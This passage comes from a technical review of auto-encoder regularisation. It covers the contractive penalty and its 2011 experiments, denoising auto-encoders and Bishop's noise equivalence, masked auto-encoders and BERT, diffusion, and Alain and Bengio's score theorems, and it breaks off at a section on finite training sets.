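For most models, the ratio fell as r grew. It must eventually fall for any sigmoid code, because two codes of 1,000 outputs between 0 and 1 can't be more than √1000 ≈ 32 apart, however distant the inputs. For the contractive auto-encoder, the ratio rose until r reached about the largest distance between two training examples, then fell. Its contraction was therefore strongest close to the data, as hypothesised. The denoising auto-encoder with Gaussian noise was the only other model whose ratio didn't fall steadily. Stacking a second contractive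 layer on the first made the contraction stronger and kept it level over a longer distance.

These curves mainly measure contraction in directions that leave the manifold. If the manifold has 20 dimensions in a space of 784, a random step has on average 20/784, or 2.6%, of its squared length along the manifold. The curves show strong contraction around the data but can't show that directions tangent to the manifold are spared, so they complement the spectra rather than confirm them.

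### The experiments of 2011

At the time, researchers often trained deep networks one layer at a time without labels, then used the result as the starting point for supervised training. Rifai and colleagues tested their method this way. They trained a layer of 1,000 units, added an output layer with random weights and then trained the whole network on the labels. They chose λ and the other settings by the validation error after supervised training, so the labels influenced which code they selected.

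The comparison included plain auto-encoders, auto-encoders with weight decay and denoising auto-encoders with either Gaussian noise or masking, which sets random pixels to zero. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it also included a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probabilistic model whose encoder has the same form. The table gives the Jacobian norms and saturation shares of the codes before the supervised stage.

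| Model | MNIST: test error | Jacobian norm (×10⁻⁴) | Saturated units | CIFAR-bw: test error | Jacobian norm (×10⁻⁵) | Saturated units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 1.14% | 0.73 | 86% | 47.86% | 2.40 | 86% |
| Denoising, Gaussian | 1.18% | 0.86 | 18% | 54.81% | 4.94 | 20% |
| RBM | 1.30% | 2.50 | 79% | – | – | – |
| Denoising, masking | 1.57% | 7.87 | 68% | 49.03% | 4.85 | 81% |
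| Weight decay | 1.68% | 5.00 | 13% | 55.03% | 34.9 | 23% |
| Plain | 1.78% | 17.5 | 50% | 55.47% | 44.9 | 23% |

The norms are presumably scaled down, since an encoder with a true norm of 0.0001 would barely respond to its input, so they are safe to use only for comparing models. Rifai and colleagues also remark that the norm correlates with the test error, but whether their method worked is a separate question.

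With a linear encoder, the contractive penalty is equivalent to weight decay, so comparing the two requires a nonlinear encoder. In that comparison, the contractive penalty gave a lower error than weight decay on both data sets, by about half a percentage point on MNIST and seven points on CIFAR-bw. As expected, its codes also had more saturated units, six or seven times as many on MNIST and about four times as many on CIFAR-bw.

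The contractive auto-encoder's lead over the best denoising auto-encoder was much smaller. On MNIST, their test errors of 1.14% and 1.18% differ by only four of 10,000 images, which is well within chance. Their codes were also about equally insensitive, although 86% of the contractive model's units were saturated, compared with 18% of the denoising model's. The denoising model presumably reached its low Jacobian norm through small weights, so saturation isn't necessary for an insensitive code or a low error. On CIFAR-bw, the contractive model's error was lower than that of the denoising model by about 1.2 percentage points with masking noise and seven with Gaussian noise.

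Rifai and colleagues then compared stacks of one and two contractive layers with published results for three-layer stacks of other kinds. They used seven image problems that were deliberately harder or artificial. The five based on digits each had 10,000 training and 50,000 test images. The table gives the test errors in per cent.

| Task | Plain, 3 layers | RBM, 3 layers | Denoising (masking), 3 layers | Contractive, 1 layer | Contractive, 2 layers |
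|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small training set (basic) | 3.46 | 3.11 | 2.84 | 2.83 | 2.48 |
| Rotated digits (rot) | 10.30 | 10.30 | 9.53 | 11.59 | 9.66 |
| Digits on random noise (bg-rand) | 11.28 | 6.73 | 10.30 | 13.57 | 10.90 |
| Digits on photographs (bg-img) | 23.00 | 16.31 | 16.68 | 16.70 | 15.50 |
| Rotated digits on photographs (bg-img-rot) | 51.93 | 47.39 | 43.76 | 48.10 | 45.23 |
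| Tall or wide rectangles (rect) | 2.41 | 2.60 | 1.99 | 1.48 | 1.21 |
| Rectangles with photographs (rect-img) | 24.05 | 22.50 | 21.59 | 21.86 | 21.54 |

Two contractive layers had the lowest error on four of the seven tasks. Their lead was clear on basic, bg-img and rect, but on the rectangles with photographs it was only 0.05 points, far smaller than the 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. They tied on the rotated digits. Adding the second layer lowered the error on every task, though only slightly on the rectangles with photographs.

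The contractive models did clearly worse on two tasks. On rotated digits over photographs, three denoising layers did better by about 1.5 points. On digits over random noise, three RBM layers had an error more than four points lower.

The noise task may be hard for contractive codes because it violates the manifold hypothesis. Every background pixel varies independently from one image to the next, so the data vary in hundreds of directions unrelated to the digit. The encoder must be sensitive to this noise to reconstruct the input, and the penalty does not distinguish the noise from the strokes. The other auto-encoders did about as badly, with errors between 10% and 11.3%, which suggests that the difficulty comes from reconstructing the input rather than from the contractive penalty. Rifai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

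### From infinitesimal to finite changes

A derivative describes the response to an infinitesimal change, so a small derivative at x does little to guarantee a small response to a larger step. For example, the unit with a weight of 6 has a derivative of 0.015 at the training example x = 1 but 0.27 at x = 0.5, where it is eighteen times more sensitive.

Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011), in *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, extend the robustness further from the example by also penalising changes in the Jacobian. The objective gains the term

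γ E‖J_f(x) − J_f(x + ε)‖²,

where ε is Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each input, E is the average over that noise and γ sets the strength. For small noise, the difference of the two Jacobians is approximately the matrix of second derivatives applied to ε, so the term approximates σ² times the sum of all squared second derivatives. Computing those directly would be prohibitive, since 1,000 units and 784 inputs have over 600 million of them. The random version needs only the Jacobian at one or a few noisy copies of each example.

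In the one-unit example, the first-order penalty alone favoured large weights by a wide margin, and the second-order term reverses that preference. If the noise moves the input from 1 to 0.5, the squared change in the derivative is 0.066 with a weight of 6 and 0.0015 with a weight of 1. With λ and γ both set to 1, the total penalty is about 0.066 for the larger weight and 0.040 for the smaller one. The second-order term thus discourages codes that are flat at the examples and steep just beside them, and favours manifolds that bend gently.

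Rifai and colleagues pre-trained a network with two layers of 2,000 units in this way. After supervised training, it reached an error of 1.04% on MNIST, or 0.81% when they added the tangent classifier's penalty. The 1.04% isn't directly comparable with the first-order method's 1.14%, which came from one layer of 1,000 units. With only 100 labelled digits and the rest of the training set unlabelled, this kind of pre-training roughly halved an ordinary network's error, from 25.8% to 13.5%.

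The results were less favourable when the same group classified test examples by their nearest neighbours among 1,000 labelled ones, with no supervised training of the code. A single contractive layer raised accuracy on MNIST from 86.9% to 90.6%, but it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (25.4% with raw pixels, 25.1% with the code) and slightly lowered accuracy on a forest-cover data set, from 70.2% to 69.5%. The large gains elsewhere therefore depended partly on the supervised stage that followed.

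### Encoder-Jacobian penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the original penalty, sometimes on data other than images. *COLA* (Mandivarapu, 2025) compresses LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a frozen language model to a new task. A contractive auto-encoder with λ = 0.0001 turns each adapter into a short code, 50 numbers long in the GPT-2 experiments, and its decoder rebuilds the adapter when the task recurs. Mandivarapu chose a contractive auto-encoder because it proved more stable than variational auto-encoders, which encode each input as a probability distribution. The system discards the encoder after training, so it makes no direct use of the encoder's insensitivity to input changes, on which Rifai and colleagues based their case.

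*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) extends the formula from auto-encoders to supervised networks. Its regulariser is the squared slope of each unit times its squared weight norm, summed over each layer and averaged over layers. This takes less computation than the Jacobian of the whole network, but it measures something different, since one layer can magnify a change that the next one suppresses. With ReLU units, it amounts to weight decay on the active units.

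Martnishn ran 960 experiments, covering four activation functions, six regularisation settings, eight data sets and five random seeds. The average accuracy was 76.70% with the contractive penalty and 76.27% without any regulariser. The contractive penalty's advantage was statistically significant over no regulariser, weight decay and a penalty on the input gradient of the loss. It was not significant over dropout, which switches off random units during training, or spectral normalisation, which limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The largest advantage, 1.3 points over the average of the other settings, was on digits with 3,500 training examples and 40% of the labels corrupted. The contractive penalty therefore helps a little as a general-purpose regulariser, mostly where data are scarce.

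Noise can produce the same contraction without an explicit Jacobian term. In image compression, an encoder turns a picture into a code that should take few bits to store. *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression* (2026) derives a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian that arises from noise during training. The penalty weights the components of the code using information from the entropy model, which estimates how many bits the code needs. Encoders trained with this method were on average 12.0% less sensitive along 64 random directions in pixel space than those trained without it, with reductions between 9.2% and 14.7% across compression levels.

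Other recent methods control the Jacobian without pushing all of it towards zero. *Twincher* (2026), a method for robots and other physical systems, in effect includes a contractive penalty that applies only to input directions carrying no information about the quantity of interest. This requires knowing which directions those are, whereas Rifai and colleagues relied on the reconstruction loss to determine them.

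Where collapse is the main danger, a regulariser can aim to preserve sensitivity instead of reducing it. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) considers an encoder regulariser that pushes the Jacobian towards orthogonality. For a linear encoder with fewer outputs than inputs, this means singular values of one, so the code retains full sensitivity in as many directions as it has components. *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (2026) tests a similar target on the decoder by penalising ‖J_gᵀJ_g − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. This term is zero when the decoder preserves the length of every small change in the code. Computing the term exactly and estimating it randomly gave much the same results in those experiments.

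Some methods without a decoder may constrain the encoder's Jacobian through their ordinary loss. Barlow Twins trains an encoder on two altered copies of each image and discourages correlations between different components of the two codes. According to *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026), this biases the Jacobian towards responding in many independent directions. The derivation approximates the correlations by J_f Σ J_fᵀ, where J_f is the Jacobian and Σ is the covariance of the alterations. This approximation requires the alterations of the two copies to be correlated, because independent ones would cancel on average.

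## Denoising: insensitivity through corrupted inputs

Adding noise to the inputs during training can also make an auto-encoder insensitive, and it needs no derivatives. A denoising auto-encoder receives a corrupted copy of each example and learns to return the original. Researchers had trained networks on this task since 1987 as associative memories, which recall a stored pattern from a damaged version. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) used this task to learn features for deep networks, three years before the contractive auto-encoder appeared.

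The hypothesis behind denoising auto-encoders was that a partly destroyed input should yield almost the same code as the intact one. The reasoning was that the structures worth representing in an image depend on evidence from many pixels, so a subset of the pixels should be enough to detect them. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) defined a good representation as one that the encoder can compute reliably from a damaged input and that helps to restore the clean one. The first condition requires insensitivity to the damage, and the second rules out a constant code. Vincent and colleagues used denoising only as a means of learning such codes, and judged the codes by how well a classifier performed with them.

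### The algorithm

Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a training example x and draw a random corrupted version x̃.
2. Encode the corrupted version, h = s(Wx̃ + b), where s is the sigmoid.
3. Decode the result, z = s(W′h + b′), leaving out the sigmoid if the inputs are real-valued.
4. Compute the loss between z and the clean x, using squared error or cross-entropy.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent.

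Each example gets a new corruption every time it comes up in training. After training, the encoder takes clean inputs. To build a deep network, one trains a second denoising auto-encoder to reconstruct the first one's codes for clean inputs from corrupted versions of those codes.

Vincent and colleagues used three kinds of corruption. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with variance σ² to every component. Masking sets a fixed fraction of the components, chosen at random, to zero, so masking 25% of a 784-pixel digit zeroes 196 pixels. Salt-and-pepper noise also picks a fraction of the components at random, but sets each to its lowest or highest possible value with equal probability. Gaussian noise changes every component a little, while masking and salt-and-pepper noise destroy some components and leave the rest intact.

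Copying the input no longer gives zero loss, however wide the code is, because a copy includes the corruption. If the data lie near a manifold, most corrupted examples lie further from it than the originals, and the network learns to move the corrupted examples back towards the manifold.

### What small noise does to the loss

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the effect of small input noise for a network with any kind of target. For an auto-encoder with squared error, the calculation starts by expanding the reconstruction of a noisy input to second order. Output k becomes

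r_k(x + ε) ≈ r_k(x) + Σᵢ εᵢ ∂r_k/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ ∂²r_k/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The next step is to subtract the clean x_k, square the result, add over the outputs and average over the noise. Terms with a single εᵢ average to zero. So do products of two different components, because the components are independent. Each εᵢ² averages to σ². Up to terms of order σ², this leaves

‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖² + σ² Σₖ (r_k(x) − x_k) Σᵢ ∂²r_k/∂xᵢ².

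The first term is the ordinary reconstruction loss, and the second penalises the squared norm of the reconstruction map's Jacobian. The third multiplies each output's error by that output's curvature. Suppose a network with one input and one output reconstructs x = 1 as 0.9, with a slope of 0.3 and a second derivative of −0.5. If σ is 0.1, the three terms are 0.01, 0.0009 and 0.0005, so the curvature term is more than half as large as the Jacobian term. With a second derivative of +0.5, the curvature term would be −0.0005.

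Bishop considered the full expression unsuitable for direct minimisation because the curvature term has no lower bound. But he showed that this term drops out at the minimum. A flexible network trained on squared error without noise returns the average target for each input, and small noise shifts this solution by an amount of order σ². In an auto-encoder the target is the input, so r_k(x) − x_k is of order σ². The curvature term is then of order σ⁴, which is negligible next to the Jacobian term.

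This argument requires a network that could reproduce its inputs if there were no noise. A narrow bottleneck leaves reconstruction errors that don't shrink as σ does, so the curvature term can remain. A linear map has no curvature, which is why the equivalence in the four-axis example held at any noise level and with any bottleneck.

Bishop derived a similar result for the cross-entropy loss, except that the penalty divides the squared derivatives of each output r_k by r_k(1 − r_k). This multiplies them by 4 for a mid-grey pixel with an output of 0.5 and by about 21 for a nearly white one with an output of 0.95, so the same small change in output is penalised about five times as heavily in the nearly white pixel.

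Alain and Bengio state the result for auto-encoders as their Proposition 1. They assume independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each input and a reconstruction map that approaches the identity as σ goes to zero. The denoising loss then equals

E[‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖²] + o(σ²),

where E is the average over the data and o(σ²) stands for terms that shrink faster than σ². This is the reconstruction penalty of the linear example, with the noise variance as its weight. Alain and Bengio call a network trained directly on the expression in brackets a reconstruction contractive auto-encoder, and they use it to link the trained map to the score.

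The assumption that r approaches the identity limits what the proposition can explain. A network that nearly reproduces every input has lost little sensitivity, except in directions where the data vary no more than the noise, so the equivalence is most accurate when the noise hardly regularises the network. In the four-axis example, noise of variance 0.001 leaves shares of 0.9998, 0.999, 0.996 and 0.91.

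### Denoising and contraction compared

The contractive penalty acts on the encoder's Jacobian, while small-noise denoising acts on the Jacobian of the whole map from input to reconstruction. The reconstruction can therefore be robust even when the code is not, because the decoder can remove a change that the encoder passes on. Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder limits this, but the code can still be more sensitive than the reconstruction. In the linear example with noise of variance 0.2, the whole network multiplies the weakest axis by 0.05. The encoder alone multiplies it by √0.05, or about 0.22, so the code responds to changes along that axis more than four times as strongly as the reconstruction does.

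Denoising estimates sensitivity from random samples, while the contractive penalty computes it exactly. For a map with singular values of 1 and 0.2, the squared Jacobian norm is 1.04. The estimate ‖Jε‖²/σ² from one Gaussian draw ε with variance σ² is correct on average but has a standard deviation of about 1.4. This error averages out over many training steps, and denoising can train an encoder of any depth without deriving or computing its Jacobian. The samples also lie at a finite distance from the example, so denoising can detect a map that is flat at the example but steep just beside it, which the first-order contractive penalty misses.

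The weight of the contractive penalty, λ, can be set freely. In denoising, the weight is the noise variance, which also determines how far the corrupted inputs lie from the originals. Making the penalty a hundred times heavier requires ten times the noise standard deviation, and the expansion may then no longer hold. A contractive auto-encoder can heavily penalise sensitivity to infinitesimal changes without making the changes themselves larger.

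### Large noise and missing inputs

Vincent and colleagues stressed in both papers that their method went beyond Bishop's result, which holds only for very small noise. Masking is a large change that destroys information, and they described the network's task as filling in blanks rather than just being smooth.

Suppose two pixels each have mean zero and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. When both are visible, the best reconstruction copies each of them, so the output for the first pixel should have zero sensitivity to the second. When the first pixel is hidden, its best linear prediction is 0.9 times the second, so the sensitivity should be 0.9. This prediction lowers the expected squared error for the first pixel from 1 to 0.19.

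A Jacobian penalty can also make some use of this correlation. Replacing both pixels with their average lowers the squared Jacobian norm from 2 to 1 and adds an error of only 0.1. But the penalty is computed only at complete examples, so it doesn't train the network's response to incomplete ones. Masking does train that response, and it can make the network more sensitive to the remaining inputs.

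A network learns nothing of this kind from masking if the input components are unrelated. In the four-axis example, which has uncorrelated inputs, a linear network trained with masking can do no better than copy the visible components. It copies the axis of variance 0.01 as faithfully as the axis of variance 4, whereas Gaussian noise of variance 0.2 would suppress the weaker axis almost completely. The benefit of masking comes from dependencies between inputs, and Vincent and colleagues expected it to make less sense for data with very few dimensions.

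The fraction of input components hidden also matters. If the components come in nearly identical pairs and training hides one at a time, the network can copy each hidden component from its partner and learn nothing else. Hiding a larger fraction often removes both members of a pair, so the network has to use less closely related components.

Vincent and colleagues also tried a variant that gives the corrupted components more weight in the loss. In the extreme case, which they call full emphasis, the loss excludes the untouched components, so copying them does not reduce it.

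### The experiments of 2010

To see which features the networks learned, Vincent and colleagues trained auto-encoders with 200 hidden units on 12 × 12 pixel patches from photographs of natural scenes. They displayed each unit's weights as a picture. Without noise or other regularisation, the pictures looked random. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, many units became edge detectors, which respond to a boundary at a particular place and angle. Salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the pixels gave similar detectors, and masking 55% of the pixels gave a mixture of edge detectors and striped gratings.

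They then tried ten strengths of weight decay between 0.0001 and 1. None produced edge detectors, and the best results were detectors of small blobs. Noise and weight decay are therefore not interchangeable in a non-linear auto-encoder. The experiment did not include a penalty on the Jacobian, so it does not show that noise differs from one. However, small noise gave the same structureless features as no noise, so the edge detectors appeared only at noise levels where the small-noise equivalence is doubtful.

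On handwritten digits, the features became larger as the corruption level rose. Vincent and colleagues trained networks from the same random initial weights, masking a different fraction of the pixels for each. Without masking, most units looked random and a few detected blobs of ink. With 25% and 50% masking, many more units detected strokes and parts of digits such as loops. A unit that detected a blob at a low masking level often detected a stroke in the same position at a higher one.

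The classification experiments compared stacks of three denoising auto-encoders with stacks of three plain ones on ten tasks, after supervised training of each whole network. Rifai and colleagues later tested contractive layers on seven of these tasks, all involving images. The denoising stacks were more accurate on all seven, by margins ranging from 0.4 percentage points (telling tall rectangles from wide ones) to 8.2 points (recognising rotated digits on photographs).

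The other three tasks were less favourable:

| Task | Plain, 3 layers | Denoising, 3 layers | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.40 ± 0.23% | 1.28 ± 0.22% | 25% masking |
| Convex or concave shapes | 18.41 ± 0.34% | 19.06 ± 0.34% | 10% masking |
| Musical genre of audio clips | 16.15 ± 1.95% | 16.02 ± 1.04% | Gaussian, 0.05 |

The differences on MNIST and on musical genre are well within the margins of error. On the shapes, the plain auto-encoder had the lower error. Vincent and colleagues do not consider this difference statistically significant, but the two 95% intervals overlap by only 0.03 points, so it may well be real. RBMs remained clearly better than denoising on digits with random-noise backgrounds, even after Vincent and colleagues tried other corruptions and the emphasised loss.

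Two further tests help explain the gains. In the first, Vincent and colleagues added noisy images to the training data of ordinary stacks of auto-encoders. This sometimes improved the results slightly and sometimes worsened them, and it did less well than denoising on all three tasks they tried. The benefit therefore came from recovering the clean input, not just from exposure to noise.

In the second test, Vincent and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the codes before any supervised training of the network. On MNIST, the error fell from 5.33% with raw pixels to 1.20% with the third layer's code. With codes from networks with random weights, classification got worse with each layer. The supervised stage therefore can't account for the whole gain, although they had used labels to choose among the trained networks. Neither test shows that insensitivity made the codes useful, since masking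 also trains a network to exploit the dependencies between pixels.

### Masked auto-encoders

Current masked auto-encoders hide far more of the input. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) examines a standard version for images. This version cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches, hides 75% of them at random and gives only the other 49 to the encoder, a twelve-layer transformer. A smaller decoder receives the codes of the visible patches and placeholders for the hidden ones, and reconstructs the hidden patches. Unlike in the networks of 2010, the encoder never receives blanked-out values, and the decoder has its own weights and architecture.

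Shrivastava and colleagues masked the same image at random 100 times and compared the resulting codes. The codes pointed in nearly the same direction and had similar lengths, between 92.4 and 95.4 for one example, whereas both direction and length varied from image to image. The code is insensitive to which patches are visible, even though two random selections of 49 patches share only about 12. This is close to what Vincent and colleagues hypothesised in 2008.

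The masked auto-encoder's loss has no term that compares codes from different maskings. The code presumably becomes insensitive to masking because the model has to predict the same picture from many different subsets of its patches. Other researchers have made this interpretation explicit by recasting masked auto-encoders as contrastive methods, which train an encoder to give similar codes to altered copies of one image. But selecting different patches is far from an infinitesimal change, and a code can be robust to it while still responding strongly to small changes in the visible pixels.

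The encoder's internal connections are consistent with the idea that it infers from distant evidence. In an ordinary vision transformer, the first layers mostly combine nearby patches, and later layers combine patches that are farther apart. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the masked auto-encoder combined patches about 80 to 120 pixels apart on average in every layer, even when they gave it complete images.

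Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analysed mathematically how masking affects an auto-encoder with one hidden unit and tied weights. In the linear case, ordinary reconstruction rewards the unit for capturing variance, as PCA does. If the loss covers only masked components, the reward depends instead on covariances between different components, because a masked component can't help to predict itself.

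For example, let two inputs each have variance 1, with covariance 0.8, and let a third have variance 3 and be unrelated to the others. The direction that weights the first two equally has variance 1.8, so PCA with one component chooses the third input. Masked prediction learns the direction shared by the first two instead, because the third input doesn't help predict the others and can't be predicted from them.

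Medina Moreira and colleagues proved a general version for data with one shared signal and independent noise whose strength varies across components. Under suitable conditions on that noise, the masked linear auto-encoder recovers the signal once the number of examples is a large enough multiple of the number of components, while PCA fails at any fixed multiple. If the noise is equally strong in all components, their calculations give the same recovery threshold for both methods, so masking has no advantage.

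This result limits the interpretation of regularisation as insensitivity to input changes. The masked auto-encoder in the example becomes insensitive to the third input, which is the one that varies most. According to Alain and Bengio's argument, a regularised auto-encoder should stay sensitive where the data vary and lose sensitivity elsewhere. With masked prediction, sensitivity depends instead on whether a variation helps to predict other parts of the input.

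Medina Moreira and colleagues also studied how much it helps to give each example new masks throughout training. Their theory predicts that using more masks per example reduces the number of examples needed. Experiments with image networks supported this when training used no other random changes. In a vision transformer, the advantage shrank considerably once they added the usual random cropping and flipping, which also change what a fixed mask hides. In a smaller experiment, a language model also benefited from more varied masks.

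### Masked text and diffusion

The language model BERT masks about 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text and learns to predict them from the rest. *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (2025) contrasts this fraction with the 75% that can work best for images, and explains such differences by a trade-off between bias and variance in the predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues point to the redundancy of images, where neighbouring patches reveal a lot about a hidden one.

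BERT's code should be robust to the loss of redundant words but very sensitive to informative ones, so insensitivity is a poor description of what BERT learns. For example, in "she tuned her ___ before the concert", replacing "concert" with "race" should change the prediction from an instrument to a vehicle. Tokens are also discrete, so a word cannot change by an infinitesimal amount, and there is no Jacobian with respect to the text itself.

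*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) places BERT on a scale of masking levels. Hiding one token at a time gives pseudolikelihood, an older method that predicts each variable from all the others. Averaging over all masking fractions, with suitable weights, gives masked diffusion, which can generate text by filling in hidden tokens step by step. BERT hides several tokens at once but uses a single masking fraction, so Dai and Du describe its representation as learned at a single noise level.

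Diffusion models for images do something similar with Gaussian noise. They learn to denoise at levels ranging from slight noise to almost pure noise, and generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it gradually. The four-axis example shows how the best linear denoiser changes over such a range:

| Noise variance | Shares of the four axes |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998, 0.99, 0.96, 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.95, 0.83, 0.56, 0.05 |
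| 10 | 0.29, 0.09, 0.02, 0.001 |

At low noise, the denoiser reproduces nearly everything, and at high noise it retains only a little of the strongest directions. A diffusion model is therefore still insensitive to input changes at each noise level, but the degree varies with the level. Features taken from inside the network may also depend on the noise level used to extract them.

Varying the noise during training can help an ordinary denoising auto-encoder too. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best noise schedule for training a small network that denoises at one fixed level afterwards. The best schedule typically started with higher noise, lowered it, then raised it moderately towards the end. Compared with constant noise at the final level, it increased the total reduction in error by about 10 to 30%. On images of the digits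 0 and 1, the gain reached 40%. They measured denoising error, so their result does not show whether such a schedule also produces better features.

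## What the trained map reveals about the data, and when it memorises

Under squared error, the best output for a corrupted input is the average of the clean inputs that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. If data are denser on one side of the corrupted input, more of the likely clean inputs lie on that side, and the average shifts towards it. The correction r(x) − x therefore points towards where data become more likely, as does the score, the gradient of the log-density. Alain and Bengio made this precise in two theorems.

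### The score theorems

Let p be the density of the data and n the variance of Gaussian noise on each input. Theorem 1 concerns the map r that minimises the expected squared denoising error. As n goes to zero, at every point where p(x) is not zero,

r(x) = x + n ∇log p(x) + o(n),

where ∇log p is the score. Theorem 2 replaces the noise with a penalty of weight n on the squared norm of the reconstruction's Jacobian. It assumes that p is differentiable and positive everywhere and that r is twice differentiable. The best map then has the same expansion, and its Jacobian is

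J_r(x) = I + n ∇²log p(x) + o(n),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²log p is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density. Both theorems assume unlimited data, perfect minimisation and a network that can represent any function. They hold point by point, so how small n has to be may differ from one input to another.

A one-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and variance v is a simple test of the theorems. Its log-density is −x²/(2v) plus a constant, so the score is −x/v and the second derivative is −1/v. The theorems therefore predict r(x) ≈ (1 − n/v)x, with slope 1 − n/v. The exact solution, for both the noise and the penalty, is the shrinkage formula from the linear example, r(x) = vx/(v + n). With v = 1 and n = 0.01, the predicted slope is 0.99 and the exact slope is 0.9901. With v = 0.01 and n = 0.2, the predicted slope is −19 and the exact slope is 0.05. The small-noise approximation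 therefore requires n to be small compared with v, the variance of the data.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, use an exact version that holds at any noise level and goes back to work by Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961. It replaces p with pₙ, the density of the noisy data. For a noisy input y, the best denoiser and its Jacobian are

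r(y) = y + n ∇log pₙ(y),

J_r(y) = I + n ∇²log pₙ(y) = Cov(x | y)/n,

where Cov(x | y) is the covariance of the clean inputs that could have produced y. In the Gaussian case, this covariance is vn/(v + n), and dividing it by n gives the slope v/(v + n) again.

### When the map is locally constant

The exact formula shows that the best reconstruction barely changes under small input changes in a direction if the clean inputs compatible with y vary little in that direction compared with the noise. For Gaussian data with variance v and noise variance n, a slope below 0.1 requires n to be more than 9v, so the noise must have more than three times the standard deviation of the data. If n is less than v/9, the slope is above 0.9 and the network nearly copies its input.

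Regularisation makes the map nearly constant only in directions where the data vary little compared with the noise. With very small noise, the map comes close to copying its input in every direction in which the density has any width. The score theorems describe small departures from copying, so they are least accurate in the directions where the map is nearly constant.

Near a manifold, the same map can almost copy its input in one direction and be almost constant in another. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along a line and 0.01 across it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The map's slope is then 0.99 along the line and 0.01 across it. If the noise falls to 0.001, the slope across the line rises to 0.99, and the map behaves nearly the same in both directions.

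### Reconstruction error and probability

Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun treated reconstruction error as an energy, a quantity that is low where data are likely. But by Theorem 1, r(x) − x is approximately n times the score, so the error instead measures how steeply the log-density changes at x, not how high it is. The error can therefore vanish between two peaks as well as at a peak, as Bengio and colleagues warned.

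Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a denoising auto-encoder trained on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. The corrections r(x) − x pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral. They shrank to zero on the arms, and also halfway between neighbouring arms, where they reversed direction. Alain and Bengio trained the network several times and chose the two most visually appealing results, so the pictures are a weak test of the theory.

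The Jacobian can distinguish the two cases. At a peak, the second derivative of the log-density is negative and the slope of r is below 1. At a low point between two peaks, the second derivative in the direction of the peaks is positive, and the slope in that direction is above 1.

Even equally likely inputs can have very different reconstruction errors. If the data in the four-axis example are Gaussian, an input 2 from the mean along the axis of variance 4 has the same density as an input 0.1 from the mean along the axis of variance 0.01, because each is one standard deviation away. But the score has length 0.5 at the first input and 10 at the second, so with very small noise the second has twenty times the reconstruction error.

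### Sampling and estimating dimension

Adding up the score along a path between two inputs gives the difference in their log-densities. Alain and Bengio used this to draw samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a random step and accepts it if the density rises, or otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. When the data lay along a curve in ten dimensions and the training noise and steps both had a standard deviation of 0.1, the samples looked much like the data. With much smaller training noise, the network never received inputs far from the curve, so its corrections there were arbitrary and could lead the sampler to places without any data.

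Rifai, Bengio and colleagues (2012), in *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders*, sampled from a contractive auto-encoder by using the leading directions of its encoder's Jacobian J. Each step works as follows:

1. Encode the current input and compute J there.
2. Draw a vector ε of small independent Gaussian numbers and add JJᵀε to the code.
3. Decode the new code to obtain the next input.

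Multiplying by JJᵀ scales each component of the random move by a squared singular value. If the singular values are 1 and 0.2, the typical move is 25 times longer in the first direction than in the second. The samples therefore move mainly along the manifold, and the decoder tends to bring back any that leave it. Rifai and colleagues proved that the process settles into a fixed distribution if JJᵀ has full rank, a condition that an overcomplete code cannot meet. The theorem does not show that this distribution matches the data distribution. In their experiments, the samples moved between different kinds of input more readily than those from RBMs and deep belief networks, which are stacks of RBMs.

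Counting the large singular values also gives an estimate of the data's local dimension. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested a similar count on images of a disc, which varied in horizontal and vertical position, size, and the brightness of disc and background. These images form a five-dimensional manifold, so at low noise the best denoiser's Jacobian should have five eigenvalues near 1 and the rest near 0. After training on 100,000 such images, the five leading eigenvectors closely matched the five tangent directions. However, other eigenvalues were also well above zero, and their number grew as the noise fell. Their eigenvectors were wave patterns along the disc's edge and across the background, which the researchers attribute to a bias of the network. Counting eigenvalues would therefore overestimate the dimension of these data.

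*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two other ways to estimate the manifold's dimension. The first uses the fact that, at low noise, the score points back towards the manifold. Scores from many points in a small neighbourhood therefore show which directions leave the manifold, and the number of remaining directions is its dimension. The second measures how quickly the log-density falls as added noise spreads the data out. In the plane, doubling the standard deviation of small noise halves the density on a line but quarters it at an isolated point.

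### Two training points

The theorems assume unlimited data, but a real training set is a finite collection of points. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give the best denoiser for such a set in closed form:

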